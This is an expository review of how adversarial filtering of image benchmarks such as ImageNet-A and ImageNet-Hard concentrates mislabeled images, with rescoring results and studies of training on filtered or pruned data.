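*Hard or Mislabeled?* filters images with 66 convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on ImageNet's labels. One of them, a ResNet-50, misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. All 66 models misclassify the same 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. ReImageNet has a definite annotation for 1,833 of these, and according to it, 61% are mislabeled. The figure is 69% according to ReaL, so both relabelings indicate that most of these images are mislabeled.

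Another 26% of the surviving images have a correct label but show objects from several classes, so a classifier may have named a different object in the image. Someone building a harder test would want correctly labeled images of a single ImageNet object that every classifier got wrong, but only 11% of the survivors, or 204 images, meet that standard.

For 71% of the surviving images, at least one of the 66 classifiers named a class that the annotators had found in the image. With 66 answers per image, a few of these matches could be luck. Still, for most of the surviving images, some classifier gave an acceptable answer that counted as wrong because it didn't match the original label.

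Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a similar problem with a single model in *When does dough become a bagel?* A large vision transformer made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation images, judged by labels that already allowed several classes per image. A panel of five people reviewed them all and decided that 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right or debatable, or the label was bad. They reached the same verdict on 47 of 100 sampled mistakes on ImageNetV2.

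The 44% isn't directly comparable with Guo's 28% for the ResNet-50, because it comes from a much more accurate model and includes cases where the model's answer and the label were both correct. The panel also found 155 major errors, which would be obvious to a person who knew the classes. The images a strong model misses therefore include real failures as well as correct answers that were marked wrong.

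### How a filter concentrates wrong labels

The share of wrong labels among survivors depends on how often each kind of image survives:

θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of all images that are mislabeled, f is the share of all images that survive, and c is the share of mislabeled images that survive. Out of N images, fN survive, and πcN of those are mislabeled. The share of survivors that are mislabeled is therefore θ = πc/f.

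The filter with 66 classifiers keeps 3.8% of the images, and 61% of those are mislabeled. Since 11.1% of the images were mislabeled before filtering, about 21% of the mislabeled images survive, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labeled ones.

| Filter | Wrongly labeled images kept | Correctly labeled images kept | Wrong labels among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 59% | 19% | 28% |
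| All 66 classifiers | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

The stricter filter, which uses 66 classifiers, removes most of the wrongly labeled images but an even larger share of the correctly labeled ones. A wrongly labeled image is about three times as likely as a correctly labeled one to survive filtering by the ResNet-50, and about 13 times as likely to survive filtering by all 66 classifiers.

A classifier can match a wrong label. One likely reason is that the training images came from the same collection process, so a network can learn ImageNet's labeling patterns along with its objects. Beyer and colleagues found such a pattern in pictures labeled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid classes at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two strong networks matched it 71% of the time.

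Filtering with a more accurate model leaves a larger share of mislabeled images. Of the images AlexNet misclassifies, 18% are mislabeled, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes on correctly labeled images, so mislabeled images make up more of its errors. A benchmark builder who uses a newer model to get harder images will therefore tend to get a larger share of mislabeled ones.

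Extreme filtering does nearly the same thing as a search for label errors. Guo ranked the validation images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the official label, which is a common way to find suspicious labels. Of the lowest-ranked images, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the images that survived an equally strict filter, and the two sets shared 77% of their images. Benchmark builders who filter this way therefore keep images that a researcher cleaning a dataset would recheck or discard.

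### A curve that predicts the share

Guo fitted a curve to the results of 462 filters built from the 66 classifiers. Some required more classifiers to fail, and others required a classifier to fail on more random crops of the same image. Both ways of making a filter stricter gave similar results. For filters that add classifiers, the curve is approximately

θ = 1.48 × π × f^(−0.42)

Each time the share of images that survive halves, the share of wrong labels grows by about a third. The formula summarizes the filters it was fitted to and isn't a general law. With no filtering (f = 1), it gives 16% wrong labels instead of the true 11.1%.

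Guo then tested the curve on filters built from other kinds of model. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, both for 213 filters made from 22 image-text models and for 181 filters made from 14 classifiers pre-trained on very large collections. Assuming that filtering leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged, or that every wrongly labeled image survives, gave errors of at least 29 points. The curve was also clearly better than a stronger alternative, a fitted rule in which a constant share of the wrongly labeled images survives, which was off by 6.9 points for the first group and 6.3 for the second.

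These tests used new models but the same photographs. The next table adds Guo's replays of published filters on the ImageNet validation images and three filters on ImageNetV2, which has an independent human relabeling.

| Filter | Images kept | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
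| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 classes | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| ImageNetV2, a ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| ImageNetV2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 20.6% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
| ImageNetV2, all 66 fail | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |

The curve predicts too few wrong labels for the stricter ImageNetV2 filters, but this result depends on how wrong labels are identified. When Guo used two AI models as judges instead of the human relabeling, the share of wrong labels for the strictest filter was 53%, slightly below the prediction for that comparison.

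The curve also predicts too few wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, where its average error is 10.1 points. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels disagree with the most common human answer, but 7 of the 13 images left after one of the strictest filters were mislabeled. The best filter model for CIFAR-10 misclassifies only 0.8% of the test images, so the filter leaves few correctly labeled ones. The curve came from ImageNet, where even good classifiers misclassify many correctly labeled pictures, and it can't be expected to hold on a dataset where they misclassify hardly any.

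Meding and colleagues had earlier concluded that label errors enlarge the group of "impossible" images, the 11.5% that nearly all their models missed, but don't cause it. For a filter that keeps 11.5% of images, Guo's curve predicts that about 40% of them would be mislabeled. Most impossible images would then have correct labels, which fits that conclusion, but label errors would have far more than the minor influence Meding and colleagues describe. They identified errors with an automatic tool, which may have missed many that ReImageNet's annotators caught.

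### Why ImageNet-A's rule doesn't fit

The curve's largest error in the table is for ImageNet-A's filtering rule. Guo reran that rule with one ResNet-50 on the 10,000 validation images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, 6.5% of which are mislabeled. As in the original filter, the network could choose only among those 200 classes.

Guo's follow-up suggests that the short list of classes explains why the prediction was off. When the same network classified images using all 1,000 classes, three times as many images survived, and the measured share of wrong labels was within four percentage points of the prediction.

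| Classes the network can choose | Images kept | Wrongly labeled images kept | Correctly labeled images kept | Wrong labels among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9% | 30% | 5.3% | 28% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.9% | 24% |

When the network can't choose from the other 800 classes, it is more likely to predict the official label, whether that label is right or wrong. The restriction therefore reduces the numbers of correctly labeled and mislabeled survivors by roughly the same proportion. The filter keeps fewer images, but it is no better at separating wrong labels from right ones.

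The correctly labeled surviving images also tend to show smaller objects. The labeled object covers a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images in the 200 classes. This fits the earlier finding that small objects account for some of ImageNet-A's difficulty.

### The released ImageNet-A

Even with the short list, filtering raised the share of wrong labels from 6.5% to 24%. The released ImageNet-A seems to have a smaller share. A volunteer judged 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers and reached a decision on 140. Of these, 14 had a wrong label (10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%).

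Manual review is a plausible reason for the lower share, since the students chose only clear photographs. AdVQA, a dataset of questions about images, offers a hint that such checks work. Its questions all fooled models, and people confirmed that each could be answered from the picture. No answer had the support of half the annotators on 10.5% of its questions, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary dataset of the same kind. The two datasets also have different questions and pictures, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

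Subtracting 10% from 24% would not give the effect of ImageNet-A's manual review, because nobody has measured the share of wrong labels just before that review. ImageNet-A's photographs came from different sources than ImageNet's, and their labels may have been better or worse to begin with. The replay also left out the second ResNet-50 and the cap on repeated confusions.

The 10% estimate is uncertain. The volunteer marked 60 of the 200 images unclear, so the share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. On test images with known answers, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejected no correct ones. Adjusting for these misses raises the estimate to 14%. The comparison with ImageNet's overall 11.1% also favors ImageNet-A, because ImageNet's share is only 6.5% in the same 200 classes. The interval includes both ImageNet figures, so the audit shows no clear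 excess of wrong labels in ImageNet-A but doesn't rule one out.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the errors in a different way. They took the 3,541 ImageNet-A images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2, gave the same answer. This shared answer contradicted the label in 14.8% of them. On ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes, the models' shared answers were wrong by ReImageNet's labels only 2.6% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong labels:

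(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433 images

This is 5.8% of ImageNet-A, and they present it as a lower bound. But the calculation assumes that two models share mistakes as rarely on ImageNet-A as on ordinary photographs. The filter selected images that mislead classifiers, so shared mistakes could well be more common there. If they are, the true number of wrong labels could be below 433.

### The released ImageNet-Hard

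ImageNet-Hard has a more serious labeling problem. Guo matched 5,646 of its images to the ImageNet photographs they came from, and 5,464 of these had a definite ReImageNet annotation. In 32% of those 5,464, the annotators found none of the classes that the benchmark accepts as correct. The builders estimated 14.7% for the whole benchmark, but they didn't describe how they inspected the images.

The volunteer also reviewed 200 images from ImageNet-Hard's other sources and rejected 41% of the 143 labels they could decide on. The rejection rate was 34% for sketches and 66% for ObjectNet photographs. ObjectNet's labels come from how the photographs were taken, so some of the rejected labels may be correct names for objects that are hard to recognize. Combining both halves, Guo estimates that 36% of the whole benchmark is mislabeled.

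When Guo replayed ImageNet-Hard's filter, 53.6% of the surviving images had wrong labels, compared with 32% in the released set. Manual review probably explains part of the difference, since the builders removed 2,280 ambiguous images. Added corruption may also contribute, because it can make CLIP fail on correctly labeled pictures, which lowers the share of wrong labels among the survivors. The replay kept only about 1,650 validation photographs, so most of the 5,646 matched images must be copies to which the builders had added fog, noise or similar effects. Guo counted 4,551 of the matched images as unchanged, but compared them as 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails, in which fine noise would hardly show.

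The replay of ImageNet-D's filter can't substitute for an audit of the released dataset either, because the replay used photographs, while the dataset consists of generated images that people checked by hand.

### What correcting the labels does to scores

Guo rescored 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. One of them, lenient scoring, accepts both the original answers and the additional classes that ReImageNet's annotators found. It raises the best score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but a classifier still gets credit for matching an original label that is wrong.

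Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the annotators found, and it leaves out the 697 images in which they found none. On the remaining 4,767 images, the best classifier's accuracy rises from 64.3% to 65.3%. The interval for this 1.0-point gain runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so there may be no real gain.

The total changes little because larger gains and losses nearly cancel. The classifier gains credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong, which adds about nine points, and loses credit for 13% of those previously marked right, which subtracts about eight. Strict scoring leaves out 697 images in which the annotators saw no ImageNet object, yet the classifier had matched the official label on 51% of them. Either it had learned ImageNet's labeling mistakes, or the annotators had overlooked some objects. If they overlooked many, the 32% estimate for ImageNet-Hard is too high.

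Strict scoring barely changes the ranking. Classifiers in the top ten move at most two places, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) is 0.93. The labeling errors seem to lower most classifiers' scores by similar amounts.

Correcting the labels affects a comparison more when it includes models that weren't trained on ImageNet's labels. On the 48,114 validation images that contain an ImageNet object, Volkov and colleagues found that the new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%, so the gap between the two models shrank by about five points.

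The same bias affects effective robustness. On ImageNet-Hard, 22 image-text models score on average 3.7 points below what their standard accuracy predicts with the original answers, and 2.1 points above it with corrected answers. However, Guo used lenient scoring here and, for the half without human corrections, relied on two AI judges whose options came partly from an image-text model. On the ImageNet half, which has human corrections, the average rises only from −12.5 to −8.4 points. So wrong labels made the image-text models look less robust than they are, but it is uncertain whether they are more robust than the ImageNet-trained classifiers on these images.

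### Checking the survivors before release

Guo suggests that benchmark builders replay a filter on relabeled images before releasing a dataset and report the share of wrong labels among the surviving images. The replay should use both the full list of classes and any shorter list. For a new collection, where the curve may be off by ten points or more, people would also need to check a sample of the surviving images directly. Maintainers of existing benchmarks could publish corrected answers so that developers can report both scores.

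Dataset builders can also filter first and then keep only images whose labels people have confirmed. Guo tried this on the validation set, keeping the surviving images that show a single, correctly labeled ImageNet object according to both relabelings. The accuracies below are averages for 36 classifiers that were not used in the filtering.

| Classifiers that must fail | Survivors | Wrong labels | Confirmed images | Accuracy on survivors | Accuracy on confirmed images |
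|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38% | 694 | 28% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42% | 444 | 22% | 44% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61% | 41 | 7% | 25% |

The same classifiers average 79% on the whole validation set, so the confirmed images are still hard. The check also removes scenes with several objects, so removing wrong labels doesn't account for all of the rise in accuracy. Only 444 images remain in one set and 41 in the other. The standard error is 2.4 points at 44% accuracy on the first set and nearly seven points at 25% on the second. Some classifiers changed rank by as many as 8 places on the first and 13 on the second, and chance could explain much of that.

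The mildest of these filters leaves the most images with confirmed labels, which is one reason to filter less strictly and spend more effort on checking labels. A larger starting collection would also help, but someone would have to relabel the images that pass the filter.

Vasudevan and colleagues built a test of this kind, ImageNet-M, from the major errors their panel had identified. They kept 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made a major error, then tried to list every other class that a future model could reasonably name. Later, a version of CoCa that hadn't been used to select the images got 42 of the 68 right. With so few images, the test can't distinguish models of similar accuracy, but a low score is much harder to blame on the labels.

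Even this check was incomplete. Four newer models gave five answers on ImageNet-M that the panel hadn't considered, and one of those answers was correct, so the panel added it to the accepted answers. Working on a larger scale, Volkov and colleagues repeatedly revised their class definitions as new images exposed problems, and their annotators are still verifying ReImageNet. A filtered benchmark needs similar updates. Otherwise, the first model to recognize an object missing from the accepted answers will be marked wrong.

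## Training on the examples that filtering keeps

The remaining claim is that filtering produces better training data. To test this, Le Bras and colleagues trained two EfficientNets on each of three versions of ImageNet and scored them on ImageNet-A.

| Training images | EfficientNet-B5 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Random 40% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Filtered by AFLite | 7.2% | 10.4% |

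Both networks score higher when trained on the filtered images than on random ones, but only about half as well as they do with the full data. EfficientNet-B7 loses 12.1 points when it trains on a random 40%, and AFLite's selection recovers 1.9 of them. Someone who already has all of ImageNet would lose about ten points by filtering it first. Part of that loss may come from shorter training, since the networks took 2.5 times as many steps on the full set as on 40% of it.

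### Possible sources of the 1.9-point gain

A gain of 1.9 points means about 143 more correct answers on ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 0.48 points, so the gain is roughly four standard errors. EfficientNet-B5's gain of 1.3 points is a little over three standard errors. The choice of test photographs is therefore unlikely to explain either gain.

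That calculation treats the trained networks as fixed. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starting points also get different scores, and Le Bras and colleagues report no repeated runs for ImageNet. They repeated their main language experiments five times because earlier work had found large differences between runs. The improvement in both EfficientNets is some evidence that the gain wasn't chance, but both may have used the same random subset, so an unlucky draw could have lowered both random-subset scores.

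The size of the filtered set is a more serious problem. The paper gives it as both 40% and 50% of ImageNet, and the appendix uses 50% for this experiment. Going from 40% to 100% of the data raises EfficientNet-B7's score by 12.1 points, or about 0.2 points for each extra percent of ImageNet. By this calculation, an extra 10% of ImageNet would add about 2.0 points for EfficientNet-B7 and 1.8 for EfficientNet-B5. Both figures exceed the gains in the table, so if the appendix is right, the extra images alone could explain the entire benefit of filtering.

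We also can't tell whether the gain reflects effective robustness, meaning accuracy on the shifted test beyond what a network's standard accuracy predicts, because the networks trained on filtered images have published scores on filtered validation images but not on ordinary ones. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, one point of standard accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so a lead of a quarter of a point on ordinary images would be enough to predict a gain of this size. If training on filtered images instead made the network worse on ordinary photographs, its effective robustness would have risen by more than the raw gain.

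Taori and colleagues found that training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy on both standard and shifted tests but didn't change effective robustness. Random subsets are therefore a good baseline for filtered ones. If networks trained on filtered images had higher effective robustness than networks trained on random ones, the filtering would probably be the reason, because shrinking the dataset doesn't raise effective robustness by itself.

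### Sentence pairs, where filtering beat the full dataset

The training results are better on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. Le Bras and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on all 550,000 pairs, on 182,000 filtered pairs and on 182,000 random ones. They tested each resulting model on HANS, a set of pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The dog near the girl barked" contains "the girl barked" but doesn't mean that the girl barked.

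HANS has three parts. In the first, the second sentence of each pair reuses words from the first sentence in any order. In the second part, it repeats an unbroken run of words from the first sentence, and in the third, it repeats a complete grammatical phrase.

| Training pairs | Any order | Unbroken run | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
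| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Models trained on the filtered set scored higher on all three parts than models trained on the full set, which had three times as much data. The 18-point lead on unbroken runs is large compared with the variation between the five training runs. The lead on complete phrases is less certain, because the filtered models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points.

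These scores cover only the pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 100%. AFLite's filtered data have many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so the models trained on them may have done better partly because they learned to answer "neutral" more often. Scores on the pairs in which the second sentence does follow would show how much this matters.

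Other tests showed smaller differences. The filtered models were within about three points of the full-data models on seven further categories, ahead on four and behind on three. In one category, which requires knowledge of the world, training on the random subset gave the best result. For ANLI, the dataset that people wrote to fool models, the researchers trained each model further on the new data before testing it. Starting from the filtered pairs instead of the full set raised accuracy by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points in the three rounds. That comparison did not include a random subset of equal size.

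Le Bras and colleagues offer two reasons why filtering helped more with language. First, RoBERTa had already learned from a large amount of text before it was trained on SNLI, while the EfficientNets were trained from scratch. Second, ImageNet has many classes and an uneven distribution of data, which makes it harder to find a small subset that generalizes well. The amount of data per label fits the second reason, since the filtered SNLI set has an average of about 61,000 pairs for each of its three labels, while 40% of ImageNet has about 500 images for each of its 1,000 classes.

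Starting both experiments from an image model pretrained on billions of pictures would test the first explanation. If prior training is what matters, training on the filtered images should then give results closer to those from the full dataset, or even better ones.

### Training on ImageNet-A itself

Training on photographs that an image filter kept brought no clear gain. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still classified fewer than 2% of the remaining 1,500 photographs correctly. That test set was large enough to detect an improvement of even two percentage points, but the network had only 6,000 hard images to learn from.

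Training on images that a filter would not keep has helped more. Pre-training on the ordinary, unfiltered photographs of ImageNet-21K raised the ImageNet-A score. The large gain on ImageNet-D came from generated pictures, which were of an unfamiliar kind but easy enough that the filter models had classified them correctly.

### When hard examples help

Researchers who study data pruning, which means training on a chosen subset of a dataset, have examined the value of hard examples more systematically. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) noted that extra data brings diminishing returns. Cutting a model's error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as many examples, which suggests that many examples are redundant. The researchers asked whether a smaller, well-chosen set could train a model equally well.

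Their theory uses a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input by a list of weights and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with weights T gives each random input x its correct label, y = sign(T · x). A "student" trains briefly on these examples and ends up with rough weights J. Its margin on an example is

m = y (J · x)

An example with a large positive margin is easy because the student classifies it correctly and it lies far from the student's decision boundary. Examples with small or negative margins are hard. The researchers kept only the examples with the smallest margins and trained a new student on them.

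Keeping the hardest examples beats random selection when the original dataset is large relative to the number of weights. When it is small, keeping the hardest does worse than random selection, and it is better to keep the easiest. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples give a rough picture of the rule, which a model needs before it can make good use of the detail in hard ones.

Geometry helps explain the reversal. An example close to the teacher's boundary narrows down where the boundary can run, but only in one direction. A perceptron with 1,000 weights needs roughly 1,000 such examples to fix the boundary in every direction. An example far from the boundary locates it less precisely but better indicates which way it faces, so it is more useful when there are only a few examples.

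The researchers found the same reversal when they trained a ResNet-18 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. To measure difficulty they used EL2N, which is the length of a network's error vector early in training, averaged over several networks:

EL2N = ‖p − y‖₂

Here p lists the probability the network gives each class, and y has a 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the classes are cow, horse and sheep. A cow photograph with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.12, and one with 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 scores 1.21. A horse photograph mislabeled as a cow, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, scores 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.41. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring images therefore selects the mislabeled one first.

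EL2N differs from AFLite's score, which uses predictions from classifiers that didn't train on the image, but both methods discard the images that are easiest for models to classify. Sorscher and colleagues also describe a score that counts how many of a diverse group of models misclassify an image, which is even closer to an adversarial filter.

Pruning has had limited success on ImageNet. According to Sorscher and colleagues, one earlier method could discard 10% of the training images without losing accuracy, and another could discard 20%. They tested ten measures of difficulty or importance on ImageNet and found that most performed poorly, except the ones that took the most computation. Their own method, which takes less computation and needs no labels, did about as well as the best. AFLite discarded at least half of ImageNet, far more than these methods could discard without losing accuracy.

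### Pruned networks on ordinary and shifted images

*Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing training images, including taking the hardest ones by EL2N score. The table gives ordinary test accuracy on ImageNet and on NABirds, a set of bird photographs sorted by species.

| Share of images kept | NABirds, random | NABirds, hardest | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, hardest |
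|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.6% | 16.8% | 48.6% | 11.2% |
| 30% | 64.9% | 61.2% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| 50% | 73.3% | 74.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| 70% | 77.1% | 78.5% | – | – |

On NABirds, training on the hardest 10% of images gives much lower accuracy than training on a random 10%, but from 50% up, the hardest images give slightly higher accuracy. Sorscher and colleagues describe a similar reversal. On ImageNet, even training on the hardest 50%, about 640,000 images, gives accuracy on ordinary photographs three points lower than training on a random 50%.

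That drawback might be acceptable if the networks became more robust. Zhang and colleagues tested the same ImageNet networks on four shifted test sets, and the table shows the networks' scores after training on half of ImageNet. The CCS method selects images across a range of difficulty. The last row shows results for the researchers' own method.

| How the images were chosen | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-D | ImageNet-A |
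|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.2% | 50.9% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Hardest (EL2N) | 64.1% | 45.2% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| Range of difficulty (CCS) | 68.4% | 51.2% | 25.1% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| Coverage of visual patterns | 67.7% | 50.7% | 25.9% | 7.6% | 1.5% |

Training on the hardest images gave no advantage on any of the shifted tests, and it may even have reduced effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted has a slope of 1.11, so a network that is 3.1 points worse on ImageNet should be about 3.4 points worse on ImageNetV2, but the actual difference is 5.7 points.

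The ImageNet-A column provides little evidence because all the scores are close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, and Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-50s for their main classification experiments, the same design that was used to filter ImageNet-A. Scores for the EfficientNets that Le Bras and colleagues trained could differ more.

Some of the EL2N results for smaller subsets look inconsistent. With 10% of the images, the network scored higher on ImageNetV2 than on the ordinary validation images (13.4% against 11.2%), but with 30%, it scored 22 points lower (23.4% against 45.4%). No other method shows this pattern, so the results at 50% are probably more reliable.

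Zhang and colleagues also used Waterbirds, which directly tests reliance on a spurious cue, the background. Most of its training images show water birds against water and land birds against land. The measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background. If selecting hard images removes the images that a network can classify from the background, worst-group accuracy should rise.

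| Share of images kept | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, hardest | ViT-B/16, random | ViT-B/16, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.3% | 31.0% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| 30% | 67.5% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 72.9% | 68.6% | 63.2% |

Accuracy rose in only one of the six comparisons, for a ResNet-50 trained on half of the images. That network was still less accurate than one trained on the full dataset, which reached 80.1%. The results may be poor because the hardest 10% of images include too few ordinary pictures for the network to learn what the birds look like.

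Spawrious, another test with misleading backgrounds, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Training on the hardest 10% of its images scored 10.8 points higher than training on a random 10%, but training on the hardest half scored 7.8 points lower than training on a random half. These are averages over three runs, and scores for the random subsets varied irregularly with size, with a random 30% scoring higher than a random 50%. Selecting hard images evidently doesn't have a consistent effect on how much models rely on spurious cues.

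### Covering rare patterns without collecting oddities

Zhang and colleagues' own method looks for images with rare content instead of images that models misclassify. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks image features down into recurring visual patterns, first lists the patterns in each picture and how strongly each appears. The method then picks a set of images S that makes this sum as large as possible:

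F(S) = Σ log(1 + total strength of pattern c in S), summed over all patterns c

Because of the logarithm, each repetition of a pattern adds less to the sum. If each picture shows a pattern with strength 1, the first adds 0.69 and the hundredth adds only 0.01. A picture of a cow on a beach would add more than another picture of a cow in a pasture, provided that few of the chosen pictures already show beaches.

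Rarity alone was a poor guide, because an image can be rare without being useful. The method therefore also gives credit to an image for patterns that appear in similar images, which favors rare patterns that recur. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the images scored 12.0% without this credit and 23.5% with the largest amount tested. On NABirds, a small amount of credit worked best.

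Some of the unusual images that AFLite keeps show a class in an uncommon but recurring way, such as a monarch with folded wings, and a network can learn that appearance from several examples. Others are oddities that don't recur. A filter based on predictability can't separate the two kinds.

The method had the best score on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D at every size tested, and at least tied for the best on ImageNet-R. Its largest lead over random selection on these sets was 1.7 points. These results weakly suggest that choosing training images carefully can improve robustness slightly, though selecting them by difficulty did not.

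### Wrong labels and neglected classes

Mislabeled images do more harm in training, where the network learns wrong answers from them, than in testing, where they lower the score. AFLite kept at least half of the images it considered, so it could at most have doubled the share of wrong labels. The random subset had no such increase, so wrong labels may have hidden some of the benefit of filtering.

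*Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) argues that methods which keep only difficult examples are unsuitable for noisy data. It proposes a score called DUAL, which combines an example's difficulty with how uncertain the network's predictions for it are during training. A mislabeled picture is often difficult even though the network's predictions for it are not uncertain, because the network consistently predicts the same class and that class differs from the label.

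The researchers tested this on a dataset to which they had added wrong labels. When DUAL discarded 10% of the examples, nearly all of those were mislabeled. Networks trained on the remaining examples did better than a network trained on everything, even when DUAL discarded as much as 70%. Real datasets have fewer and subtler errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ImageNet. Still, the experiment shows that a pruning method can improve on the full dataset by removing mislabeled examples, which an adversarial filter tends to keep.

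Pruning can also shift the balance between classes. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) measured accuracy on each class after pruning by several methods. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images on which a network's confidence in the right answer varies most during training. Pruning ImageNet this way gave a ResNet-50 the best average accuracy but very poor accuracy on its worst class. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, the method removed some classes entirely when it kept 10% of the images.

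EL2N did better in this respect and was among the methods with the smallest differences between classes. Keeping hard images often means keeping more of the hard classes, which can help those classes. Vysogorets and colleagues therefore separated the two effects. Their own method, DRoP, gives each class a quota according to how often a preliminary network gets that class wrong, then picks images within the class at random:

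share kept from class k = d × (1 − rₖ) / Z

Here d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, rₖ is the preliminary network's accuracy on class k, and Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, and the network is 90% accurate on one and 60% on the other. The average error rate is 25%, so to keep half of the data, DRoP keeps 20% of the easy class (200 images) and 80% of the hard one (800 images).

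On half of CIFAR-100, this raised a VGG-19 network's worst-class accuracy from 35.8% with the full data to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six points. Choosing hard images within each class was unnecessary. Random selection often worked better than the original methods, even with the class proportions those methods had produced.

A simple model shows why. Two classes lie along a line, the second twice as spread out as the first, and a classifier separates them at a single cutoff. The cutoff with the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one, while a lower cutoff misclassifies 9.1% of each. Removing the most typical examples takes more from the narrow class but barely changes the best cutoff, because the examples near the boundary stay. Removing examples at random in the same class proportions moves the cutoff toward equal error rates.

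AFLite doesn't fix the number of images it keeps from each class, so the gain on ImageNet-A could partly come from a changed mix of classes. ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If AFLite kept more images from those 200 classes than random selection did, the network would have trained on more examples of the classes in the test.

### Adversarial benchmark contamination

Filtering can distort a whole series of models if researchers also train on the filtered benchmarks. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call this "adversarial benchmark contamination" in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023). Researchers fill each new benchmark with examples that earlier models got wrong and then train new models on those examples, so the training data no longer represent the original task.

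The researchers point to language datasets made of examples that people wrote to fool a model. Models trained on these datasets usually do better on other adversarial datasets, but their results on a varied collection of outside tests have not been promising.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect on small pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They built three training sets of equal size from each collection. The first was a random sample. The second was half random pictures and half the hardest available, judged by the average error of many earlier models. The third was similar, but its random half excluded the easiest pictures. They trained a convolutional network and a simpler, fully connected one on each set. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test pictures over 20 repetitions.

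| Dataset and network | Random | Half hardest | Half hardest, no easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 90.3% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.1% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| MNIST, simple | 84.7% | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| FashionMNIST, simple | 78.3% | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, simple | 43.2% | 33.8% | 24.5% |

The extra hard pictures slightly helped the networks that did very well and badly hurt those that did poorly. The simple network lost almost 19 points on CIFAR-10 when its training data had no easy pictures. This again fits the idea that a network must learn the basics before hard examples become useful. The experiment used small datasets and did not test distribution shift, so it measures the loss of accuracy on ordinary images but not any gain in robustness.

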